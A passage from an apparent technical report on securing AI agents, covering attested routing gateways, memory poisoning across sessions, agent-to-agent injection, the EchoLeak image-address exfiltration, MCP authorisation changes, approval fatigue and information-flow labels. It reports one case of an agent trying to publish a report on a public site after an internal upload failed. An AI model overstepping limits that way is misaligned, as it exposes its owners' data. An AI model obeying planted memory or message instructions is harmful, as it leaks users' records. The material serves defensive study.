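5. The enclave asks the operator's software which provider account to use and receives a name and a key, but no network address.
6. The enclave opens a second encrypted session to an address that is fixed in its own code, and forwards the request unchanged.
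7. The response returns through the enclave to the customer. The operator's software receives only token counts, status and timing.

The fixed addresses in step 6 prevent the operator from sending the request to their own server. The order of step 4 also matters. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier gateways of this kind let customers check the enclave only after sending the request.

AEGIS's trusted path is 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request. In the researchers' tests, all four types of malicious-router attack defined by Liu and colleagues succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The small size matters because attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is safe, so somebody still has to read the code. To test whether coding agents could do this, the researchers planted ten faults in the code. One agent found eight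 and another found all ten, but the trial was small and the faults were deliberate, so an accidental flaw might be harder to find.

With AEGIS, the operator can still see the length of each request and response, when they pass, how quickly the response arrives, and which provider and account handle them. Xie and colleagues therefore define confidentiality to mean that the operator can't tell two requests apart if both would produce the same lengths, timings and other visible details. If the support agent's emails about refunds were always much longer than its emails about deliveries, the operator might learn to recognise the refund emails by their length. Padding would hide such differences, but AEGIS doesn't add it.

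Under AEGIS, the operator can also make a request fail, and still chooses among the approved accounts. The design assumes a single operator with its own provider accounts, so it wouldn't secure a chain of resellers. It also assumes that the provider and model are honest, so it would have delivered a customer's request intact to any of the providers that Dragos's attackers had broken into.

### When the provider isn't safe

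The assumption of an honest provider can fail even when the company does nothing wrong. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that an outsider replaced one of its models with a version altered to remove refusals. On one standard test, refusals fell from 98 of 100 prompts to one, while scores on capability tests stayed the same. The company found no evidence that prompts had leaked. A signature from Prime Intellect would have been valid throughout, and AEGIS would have relayed the altered model's responses unchanged.

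Some providers run the model itself in an enclave, which they call private or confidential inference. The customer encrypts a prompt so that only the checked software in the enclave can read it, so a router in between passes on data it can't decrypt. If the attestation covers the model's weights as well as the software, it can also reveal whether the model has been replaced. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to Miller.

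Two incidents that month exposed weaknesses in how providers use it. Phala sells this kind of service, but an attacker took over one of its servers that was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. NEAR AI was using the enclave, but an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the software that runs the model inside it. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could have observed requests on one server on 8 November, including confidential ones.

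Outside reviewers nearly prevented the NEAR AI breach when they noted in August that some of SGLang's control functions required no password, but they missed the two further flaws that the intruder used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and says that volunteers do most of the checking. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a flaw in the encryption offered by Venice, a company that resells private inference. The key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the protected part of the request, so anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted another key and read the answers.

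Hardware protection also has limits. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack that feeds outdated encrypted data from memory to widely used Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker must control the server and have a device attached to its memory, so most remote intruders could not carry out the attack, but a dishonest data centre might be able to. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the guarantees they make for AEGIS.

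## What happens when bad data is saved in memory or passed to another agent?

The support agent's note about the late supplier can carry planted text from the supplier's page into sessions weeks later. When another employee's request retrieves the note, the page may have changed, and nobody may remember that the agent read it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents track the origins of their data, describes this as a single-run attack becoming a long-term failure of provenance.

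### From one session to the next

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as two operations. After session *t*, the software updates the store M. Before the next session, it retrieves some entries, *c*, and puts them in the context:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, sₜ)

cₜ₊₁ = R(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is everything that happened in the session, including tool results, and xₜ₊₁ is the next request. Planted text enters through sₜ, so the attacker doesn't need access to the memory store.

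Much of the damage happens when the software writes the memory entry. It often uses a model to extract facts or summarise the session, and the model can drop the source of an instruction. "The supplier's page says to send notices to a new address" can become "Send notices to the new address", which looks like the shop's own policy. The memory store then keeps that sentence among genuine policies, where users rarely check it.

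An agent usually retrieves a saved entry based on how well it matches the request, regardless of who wrote it. As with poisoned documents, an entry that matches common requests will be retrieved repeatedly. When the model uses the entry, it can't see the page the text came from, and the software may present the entry as something the user wanted.

### Five memory systems under the same attack

Yang and colleagues built 155 runs, each a series of tasks in separate sessions. Most of the tasks were everyday ones from AgentDojo. They added an attacker's text to one tool result, normally in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, with five open-source memory systems. The table covers the 93 runs whose tasks all came from one area, such as banking or travel. "Tuned" means that another model had refined the attacker's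 text for that memory system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that acted on it | Later tasks that acted on it, tuned | Runs with at least one later action, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% | 40% |
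| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% | 67% |

Storing the text was rarely the obstacle. The differences come mostly from the next two stages:

P(acted on) = P(retrieved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

For Letta, the two factors were 65% and 24%, which gives the 15% in the table. Tuning raised them to 72% and 64%, so most of the increase came from the model following the entries more often. Graphiti did better because it often stored the text but didn't return it. In one banking run, it stored the planted text word for word, but the facts it retrieved for a later request didn't include that text.

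With tuned text, the agent carried out the attack in 4–26% of the sessions in which it first read the text and in 9–46% of later tasks. The later rate was higher for all five systems, partly because the tuning rewarded later actions. A test that stops after the first session can therefore miss most of the harm.

Having a lot of harmless material already in the store gives some protection. When the researchers first loaded about 50 earlier conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas, between 0% and 5% of later tasks were affected. Letta's rate, which was the highest in the table, fell to zero. With Memora, however, 45% of the runs contained at least one harmful action. A shop whose agent handles hundreds of tasks a week would need a much lower rate per task.

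### One email and no visible sign

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. An attack succeeded only if a single email made a personal agent save a false memory, the agent's reply to the user did not reveal it, and the memory changed the agent's behaviour in a later session. The attacker could not query the agent or see its responses. The researchers trained a model to write such emails, using imitation agents on their own machines.

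On 56 test cases, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files, when it ran on GPT-5.4. It succeeded 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers report that it remained effective against defences that filter the input, train the model or restrict the system around it.

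These rates are higher than those in MemoryDojo partly because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues followed each email with a request chosen to make the agent use the false memory, whereas Yang and colleagues counted ordinary tasks, many of which the planted text had little opportunity to affect. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that users don't read the agent's memory files or watch its tool calls. That seems realistic, especially for agents that check an inbox on a schedule and contact the user only when something looks urgent.

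### MemoryTrap

Idan Habler and Amy Chang, researchers at Cisco, found a way to alter the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), a Help Net Security interview with Habler, calls the attack MemoryTrap. A malicious software package that the user agreed to install during routine project setup could rewrite Claude Code's memory files for every project on the computer. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of those files into the system prompt.

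The change survived new sessions and restarts. In the demonstration, the altered agent advised the user to keep a secret key in the project's shared source code and gave no security warning. The package wrote directly to the memory files, so neither a better summary nor a model more likely to reject suspicious data at the write stage would have helped.

In Claude Code version 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt. Cisco says this significantly reduces the problem because the memories no longer have the same authority. Anthropic also said that it fully trusts the user of the machine and any program running as that user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This position has some merit, because a malicious package can already do a great deal of harm without touching an agent. With memory, however, the harm can continue after the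 user deletes the package.

Even a model that recognises a bad memory may leave it in place. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 identified a planted rule promoting a brand and refused to follow it, but left it for the user to delete. The rule remained in memory for later sessions, where a different model might follow it. GPT-5.2 moved another planted instruction to a different file without identifying it as malicious.

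### When the text comes from another agent

A message passed between agents loses the record of its origin in much the same way. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads suppliers' pages and another sends email. The second agent receives a short request from the first but never sees the page, so it can't tell whether the request originally came from an employee or the supplier.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models with access to a computer's command line could be made to install malware. Seventeen did so when the instruction was in the user's message, and 15 when it was in a document the agent retrieved. When an agent that had read the document passed the command to a second agent, all 18 models carried it out. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models, which had all resisted the instruction in the document.

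The 100% figure is a weaker measure of ordinary reliability than it seems. The researchers called a model vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, a model that failed one time in ten would have about an 85% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 attempts.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents, but their design doesn't quite isolate that effect. The second agent's only job was to execute the instructions it received, and it saw the command without the suspicious text around it. A simpler explanation is that the first agent had removed the evidence that something was wrong. The harm is the same in practice, but the two explanations suggest different fixes. Training the second model to be warier would help with misplaced trust, but if the evidence is missing, the first agent has to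 include it in the message.

### What newer tests find

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, and reports a failure that appears only when several agents work together. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system. Filters on incoming web pages and documents couldn't stop these attacks because the messages never left the system.

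*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) found more encouraging results in a group chat, where planted prompts mostly failed to make agents reveal a secret. When one agent did reveal it, the other two did not repeat it. But in a system where one agent directed others, a prompt that failed in all five trials succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times. The numbers are very small, and revealing a secret is a different task from running a command, so these results don't contradict the 2025 study.

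Memory and messages are most dangerous together. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an experiment called AgentWorm. In it, one message made an OpenClaw agent save the attacker's instructions where it would load them at every start, then pass them to other agents. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models. Once saved, the instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Warnings in the prompt reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%.

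A filter on commands could block the immediate harm in AgentWorm but still leave the instructions in memory. The agent then becomes an "asymptomatic carrier", in the analysis's terms. It does nothing harmful itself, but it can infect other agents, and it may become dangerous if someone later gives it more permissions.

Agents may also check another agent less as they gain experience with it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) paired six models with a scripted teammate in a game. The four more capable models cut their checking by about 60–85% once the teammate had proved reliable. The game had no attacker, and the model that trusted fastest won every difficult scenario. But if someone compromised an agent after a month of good behavior, other agents would be checking it less by then. Software that applies the same check to every message avoids this problem.

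### What a signature proves

One such check is a digital signature, which the sending agent's software can add to each message. The signature prevents outsiders from posing as the shop's web-reading agent or changing its messages on the way. If it also covers the recipient's name and a number used only once, outsiders can't redirect the message or send it again.

A signature doesn't show why an agent wrote a message. If text on a supplier's page leads the web-reading agent to request an email to the wrong address, the agent will still sign the harmful request, and the signature will be valid. The same problem affects memory, because an agent can sign a note that it wrote from a stranger's text.

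*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested signatures against three kinds of memory attack. Signatures stopped entries from a writer with no registered key, but not harmful entries that the agent received through a permitted route, such as a message from another agent, and saved under its own key. They also failed when the agent summarised outside text and signed the summary. The tests used a scripted agent and fixed attacks, so they show which mechanism blocks which attacks but don't measure how often the attacks succeed against real models.

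### Keeping the source with each memory

MemLineage, the system that Ouyang and Hou built, adds a record of what each entry came from:

1. When the agent saves an entry, the software records its author, its trust level and its *parents*, meaning the earlier material that the model had in its context at the time.
2. It signs this record and adds a fingerprint to an append-only log, so nobody can delete or alter an entry unnoticed.
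3. It gives each parent a weight *w* between 0 and 1, depending on how much that parent influenced the new entry.
4. The new entry inherits the riskiest level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold τ.
5. When the agent later proposes a sensitive action, the software checks whether the action depends on an entry with an untrusted ancestor.

If *r* is the risk level, from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside content, the fourth step is

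r(entry) = max { r(parent) : w(parent, entry) > τ }

The supplier's page has level 3, so the support agent's note about it and any summary of that note also get level 3. The agent can still use the note to tell an employee that the part will be late, but not to decide where to send an email. Ouyang and Hou prove that the label survives any number of summaries, as long as every weight along the chain stays above τ.

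In the scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack and allowed every harmless task. The live tests were small. With no defence, GPT-5.3-codex took the sensitive action in 25% of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 20% of its trials. With MemLineage, neither model took it. On six AgentDojo banking tests, with an agent set up to trust tool results, the attack succeeded every time with no defence or with signatures alone, and never with MemLineage. Saving an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

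The proof depends on the weights, and they are the weak point. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, which is safe but labels many harmless entries as untrusted. A more selective method asks a second model to judge each parent's influence, which adds a model call to every write. If that judge becomes less confident at each step, the weight of link *k* might be

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22. With a threshold of τ = 0.3, the software drops the link, and the fifth summary counts as trusted even though it is derived from a stranger's web page. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the label, so a higher threshold makes the system less safe.

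MemLineage also treats an entry as trusted by default if it has no recorded parent, so its protection fails when a link is missing. A stricter setting blocks any sensitive action that relies on such an entry, but it would also stop the agent from acting on a reminder the user had saved directly, unless the user confirmed it again or the entry recorded a trusted source.

### Limits on what the store holds

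One simpler control is to keep a separate store for each user and each kind of task, which can reduce the damage without tracing every entry. When Yang and colleagues ran tasks from several areas with one shared store, text aimed at one area caused harmful actions in another with four of the five systems. Separate stores would block that route, but they would also prevent useful sharing. For example, the shop's returns agent couldn't read the delivery agent's entry saying that a supplier was running late.

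The shop can also give each note an expiry date. A note about a late delivery is probably useless after two weeks. Without an expiry date, planted text can last a long time. Letta still acted on it in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later, although the rate fell over time with the other four systems. The software should count from the date of the original source, because otherwise each new summary would postpone the expiry date.

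A person could review each entry before the agent saves it. Software outside the model has to show the reviewer the entry, because Zhang and colleagues' attack worked by keeping the memory out of the agent's reply. If there are many entries, people will probably approve them carelessly. Automatic filters can also miss harmful entries. In tests with MemPoison, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues discuss, filters let through entries that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later event triggered them.

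For the support agent, a fixed format would make most of the reviewer's checks unnecessary. If the shop's software allows a note to contain only a supplier's name, a status from a short list and a date, the page's author cannot insert an instruction, though the status could still be false.

Habler recommends source tracking, expiry dates, explicit authorisation and quarantine for suspect memories, but the Help Net Security interview gives no test results for them. Such gaps are common. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, found 660 links between an attack and a proposed safeguard, of which researchers had directly tested only 278.

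### Finding the attack and undoing it

If the controls fail, the shop needs to notice the attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied whether an agent's tool calls reveal an attack. The warning sign is a call that reads memory followed by one that sends data out. This pattern appeared in all 289 successful attacks in which the agent could obtain the attacker's planted data only through a logged memory call.

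Legitimate work often produces the same pattern, such as when a support agent checks its notes and then emails a customer. Across 13 models, the detector raised false alarms in 24.7–57.6% of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred contained an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real, or at least about 25 false alarms for each real one. When the test also checked the recipient, it still flagged 45% of legitimate external email. Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but has withdrawn that advice.

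The detector also misses attacks in the many agents that load memories automatically, because no tool call appears. Logging those retrievals would fix this, but it would not solve the problem of false alarms.

Once the shop knows about an attack, it can restore the agent's memory from an earlier copy. This is reliable if someone can tell when the attack happened, but it discards every legitimate note saved since that copy was made. Deleting only the bad entry is less disruptive but often insufficient, because the system may have already carried the planted text into other entries. With the tuned text in Yang and colleagues' main tests, 37–63% of the retrievals that brought back planted text included an entry that the system had created or rewritten after the original attack.

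Recording which entries each memory entry was derived from makes cleanup more precise, because the software can find everything derived from the bad entry. MemLineage's log also keeps each deleted entry's fingerprint and the reason for the deletion, so an investigator can see what the shop removed. The cleanup has to reach every agent that received the note or a summary of it, since any of them could pass it back, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

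## What can limit the damage at the action step?

A hostile instruction or a false note usually does harm only when the agent acts on it, which can be weeks after the agent picks it up. Suppose text on the supplier's page makes the support agent email a customer's details to a stranger. The stranger's address has a valid format, and the agent has permission both to read the record and to send email. Software that checks each call separately will allow both calls, although together they leak the record. It will also allow a refund of £500 instead of £50, because both are valid amounts.

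The shop's own task requires a read followed by a send, so the shop can't forbid that sequence outright. Some systems label data by source and track it from one call to the next. The more common limits restrict what the agent can reach, where it can send data and what a call may contain, or require a person to approve the call.

### Ways for data to leave

| Channel | Where the data travels | What sends it |
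|---|---|---|
| Email or chat | The text, an attachment | A tool call |
| Web request | The requested address, a submitted form | A tool call |
| Image in the agent's answer | The image's address | The application, when it displays the answer |
| Link in the agent's answer | The link's address | The user's click |
| Shared file, ticket or code repository | Text that other people can open | A tool call |

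Images are an easily overlooked way to leak data because the agent doesn't call a tool. It writes an image address in its answer, and the application contacts that address to display the picture. Whoever runs the server at that address receives any data the address contains. A confirmation step on the email tool doesn't prevent this leak.

Some developers stop agents from automatically opening any web address that isn't already in a public index, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body. An address containing a customer's private details is unlikely to be in the index, so the agent probably won't open it automatically. The same rule is likely to block legitimate private pages, such as the tracking page for the customer's parcel.

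### EchoLeak

In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated a complete attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's email and files. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how it worked:

1. An outsider sent an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions didn't catch it.
2. Copilot loaded the email into its context along with the user's private data.
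3. Copilot followed the instructions and put private data into the address of an image. A safeguard that removes outside links missed it.
4. The application loaded the image automatically. It could contact only approved domains, but the address was on an approved Microsoft domain.
5. A Microsoft service at that domain passed the request on, and the data reached the attacker.

EchoLeak didn't require the user to click anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls it an extended version of earlier attacks that leaked data when the user clicked a link.

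Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) says that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and that there was no evidence of its use in a real attack. The public advisory followed in June. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 in its database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

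A similar flaw became public in June 2026. This time the user had to click a link, and Copilot could treat text in the link's address as an instruction. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* advises administrators to look for unusual connections to Bing's image service, which suggests that the data again left through one of Microsoft's own services. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and nobody has reported its use in a real attack.

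### Credentials for one task

A credential, such as a password or an access key, proves the right to use a service. If an agent holds a permanent key, anyone who steals it can use the service until somebody notices. For each task, the shop's software could instead request a token that permits only the necessary operations and expires after a few minutes. The thieves Dragos caught took hours to test the keys they had copied, and such a token would have expired by then. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a "logged out" mode, where the agent works without the user's credentials.

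A short token lifetime doesn't help while the task is running, because an agent hijacked by the supplier's page can still do anything the token permits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the company has authorised. Short lifetimes are also awkward for recurring jobs, since an assistant that updates a calendar every morning needs either a lasting credential or a new approval each day.

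### What the 2026 MCP revision changed

The Model Context Protocol bases its access control on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account. The user approves access at an *authorisation server*, which gives the agent's host application a one-time code. The host exchanges the code for an access token, which it sends with every request to the tool's server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes each token valid for one server and requires other servers to reject it. A malicious email server therefore can't use the token it receives to open the customer database.

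That restriction dates from 2025. The July 2026 revision mainly tightened the steps before the host gets a token. A host may deal with a dozen authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one could trick the host into sending that server a code that another had issued. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the host must now check the issuer's name, if the response includes one, before it redeems the code. It must also keep each authorisation server's credentials separate, and register again if a tool moves to a different authorisation server.

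Permissions, which OAuth calls *scopes*, can still build up during a task. The host should begin with the minimum and ask for more when a server refuses a request. Each time it asks, it also includes everything it requested before:

S_new = S_old ∪ S_needed

This prevents the agent from losing a permission halfway through its work. But if the support agent gains the right to issue one refund, its token will probably keep that right for the rest of the task.

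The revision also removed sessions. Servers used to identify a conversation by a number in each request's header, outside the model's context. Now a server that needs to keep data between requests, such as the contents of a shopping basket, issues a *handle*, a string that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Text in the context can therefore influence which handle the model sends, and the model may reveal a handle to another tool.

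Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the new MCP specification moves security work from the protocol to developers, who must now check every request. He warns that a handle obtained through prompt injection works as a valid credential. Backslash Security, a vendor, expects developers to implement the checks inconsistently. By contrast, Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the authorisation changes as refinements that apply long-established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. Descope, which sells login and access software, agrees that authorisation stays mostly the same.

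Tabata seems right about authorisation, and Kale seems right about handles. A handle works as a credential only if the server accepts it without checking who sent it. A careful server would use the access token to identify the user and reject any handle that belongs to someone else. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises developers to do this and notes that they now have to manage each handle's owner, expiry and clean-up themselves.

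The ownership check requires a verified user, but authorisation in the protocol is still optional. Kale cites an April scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet, though that figure doesn't show how many required a login. Even with a correct check, if an employee has two customers' orders open, planted text could make the agent use the handle for the wrong order. The server would accept it because both handles belong to that employee.

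### A sandbox without stored secrets

Running the agent in a sandbox and keeping passwords and saved logins outside it leaves little for malicious code inside to steal. In Meta's example, a research assistant's browser starts without saved sessions, so a hostile page can't use the person's accounts.

The sandbox doesn't protect data that the agent needs for its task. The support agent needs the customer's address to write to her, and it can send that address elsewhere through the email tool, which must work from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

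### A list of allowed destinations

The shop can also limit the agent's network connections to a list of approved destinations. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, such a list stopped every disguised attack because the attacker's server wasn't on it. EchoLeak got past a list because an approved server forwarded the request.

A list of approved sites also fails if one of them lets anyone publish. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company with no attacker. Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A second model that reviews Claude's actions blocked the attempt. Blocking the whole site would stop programmers from doing ordinary work, since it can hold both private and public projects. Anthropic's software now checks whether a project is public, private or trusted before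 Claude sends code to it.

The support agent's list would need only a few entries, such as the supplier's site, the model provider and the email service. But the email service can deliver to anyone, so the shop still needs to control who the agent emails.

### Checks on arguments

The shop can write rules that compare the values in a call with its own records. For an email and a refund, two conditions might be

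recipient = email address on the customer's record

refund ≤ amount paid − amount already refunded

As in the database lookup, the order number comes from the employee's request. The refund rule subtracts earlier refunds because a £50 limit on each refund would still allow 100 refunds of £50.

Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that an OAuth scope may give an application access to a tool, but it doesn't determine whether a particular agent should make a particular call with particular values. The token doesn't identify the agent, so 200 agents behind one application share an identity. Tigera sells software that makes these decisions, but its description of this limitation matches the protocol's rules. A company has to check each call in its own software or in a gateway that every call passes through.

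A check limits leaks most when it permits the model only a few values. A field with *k* permitted values can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of information per call. A delivery date within the next year can carry about 8.5 bits, far too little for a name and address, whereas a 500-character email could contain several customers' records.

Even if the recipient is fixed, planted text could make the agent send the customer a link to a fraudulent site. A template that lets the agent fill in only the date would block the link, but the date could still be false.

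### Do people notice a dangerous request?

Many agents ask a person to approve an action before taking it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. A test with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. The researchers replaced one permission request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run.

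When asked to approve commands, the testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline security specialists call *approval fatigue*. Outside the test, many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

The reviewing model, which Anthropic offers as "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked only six that it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total blocked to 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%.

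Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working on unfamiliar code with nothing of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their own systems. The study reports how many dangerous commands the reviewing model caught but not how many harmless ones it blocked. The most useful finding for anyone designing an approval step seems to be that the testers became less careful as the session went on, and none of these limitations explains that.

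The reviewing model makes mistakes too. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested it with synthetic attacks, and it missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. OpenAI has since updated the version tested.

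Asking for approval less often may help. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requests people click through can create an "illusion of oversight". Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably rejected plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a plan also gives users a reason to stop and read. The shop could ask for one approval of the finished email, showing the full text and address, instead of one for each of the agent's four tool calls. If the software already prevents the agent from changing the recipient, routine emails may not need approval.

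### Did a person really click?

Software that relies on approval must also check that a person gave it. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude work on web pages using the person's existing logins. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that another extension could start one of nine built-in tasks by imitating a click. Three of those tasks read the person's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The forged click worked because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had made it. The attacker first needed an extension in the same browser that could run code on Claude's website.

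By default, the forged click loaded the task, but the user still had to approve it before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval.

Manifold Security, which found the flaw, reported it to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report that "remains open pending a complete fix". After that earlier report, Anthropic had restricted other extensions to the nine tasks; before then, they could send Claude any instruction. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) relays the researchers' complaint that this limited what an extension could ask for without limiting who could ask. The Hacker News found that version 1.0.80 still accepted forged clicks. No patch was available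 as of 14 July.

Anthropic later took the extension out of beta and let a classifier approve actions by default. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, reports that with all safeguards on, prompt injection attacks never succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 and succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5. The announcement doesn't mention forged clicks. The classifier may not stop them, because it compares each action with the user's original request. A forged click creates a request that looks genuine, and Claude's actions would match it.

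*Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a related problem in another Claude feature. The feature showed its approval requests on a web page that a malicious extension could control. Anthropic told the researchers it planned to retire the feature. Approval requests are safer in a separate window or on another device, where web pages and other extensions cannot change the text or press the button.

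### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two helps designers decide when an agent needs this kind of supervision. It allows an unsupervised agent only two of three properties: (A) untrusted input, (B) access to sensitive data or systems, and (C) the ability to change something or communicate externally. Meta shows how an email assistant could satisfy it in three ways:

- To avoid A, the assistant reads email only from trusted senders.
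- To avoid B, it runs in a test environment without private data.
- To limit C, it writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each message.

Fixing the recipient of the support agent's email would limit C without needing a person to review it. Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of A, B and C during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens private data. This suits an agent that reports back to an employee, but the support agent has to send an email after it has read both the page and the record.

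The security company Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a good starting point but not enough. It objects that human approval moves the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Anthropic's test results support this objection. Meta says the rule, when followed, "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks. That claim is fair when the safeguard is a fixed list of recipients, but not when it is a person who blocks one dangerous command in seven.

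Meta's original diagram also overstated the rule's protection by labelling every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent that reads untrusted pages and can post messages could spread spam or false information without any private data. Meta is more cautious in the text, where it says the rule addresses only the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The restrictions also make agents less useful. For example, an assistant that reads only trusted senders' email will miss a new customer's first message.

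Designers can also misjudge which properties an agent has. Copilot read email from outsiders (A) and had access to private files (B). Microsoft had tried to limit external communication (C) by removing outside links and restricting image requests to approved domains. Those limits could have made Copilot appear to satisfy the Rule of Two, but EchoLeak showed that it could still send data out through an image.

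## Can separating trusted from untrusted data prevent these attacks?

The Rule of Two applies to a whole agent or session, so it can't distinguish an email that gives a customer her delivery date from one that leaks her record. *Information-flow control* works on individual pieces of data. Software outside the model labels each value with its source and permitted readers, updates the labels as the agent works, and blocks any action the labels don't permit. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s, and FlowGuard applies a version of it inside a database. Agents are harder to control this way because a language model can mix anything it has read into anything it writes.

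### Two labels for every value

An *integrity* label shows how far to trust a value, and a *confidentiality* label shows who may read it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the pair as (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust. When the agent derives one value from two others, the software combines their labels:

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

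When a system combines two pieces of labeled data, the result is only as trusted as its least trusted input, and only people who may read both inputs may read it. Combining labels therefore never raises trust or adds readers. Some systems use secrecy levels instead of lists of readers, and there the result is as secret as its most secret input.

The support agent's data might have these labels:

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
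|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Supplier's page | Anyone | No |
| Customer's name and email address | Shop staff, that customer | Yes |
| Customer's delivery notes | Shop staff, that customer | No |
| Email to the customer with the date from the page | Shop staff, that customer | No |

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use the same default in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, letting anyone read the request. If only shop staff could read it, the agent couldn't fetch the supplier's page, because the web address might reveal part of the request.

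Costa and colleagues propose two checks before a tool call. If the call has consequences, it must depend only on trusted data. If it sends data out, every recipient must be a permitted reader:

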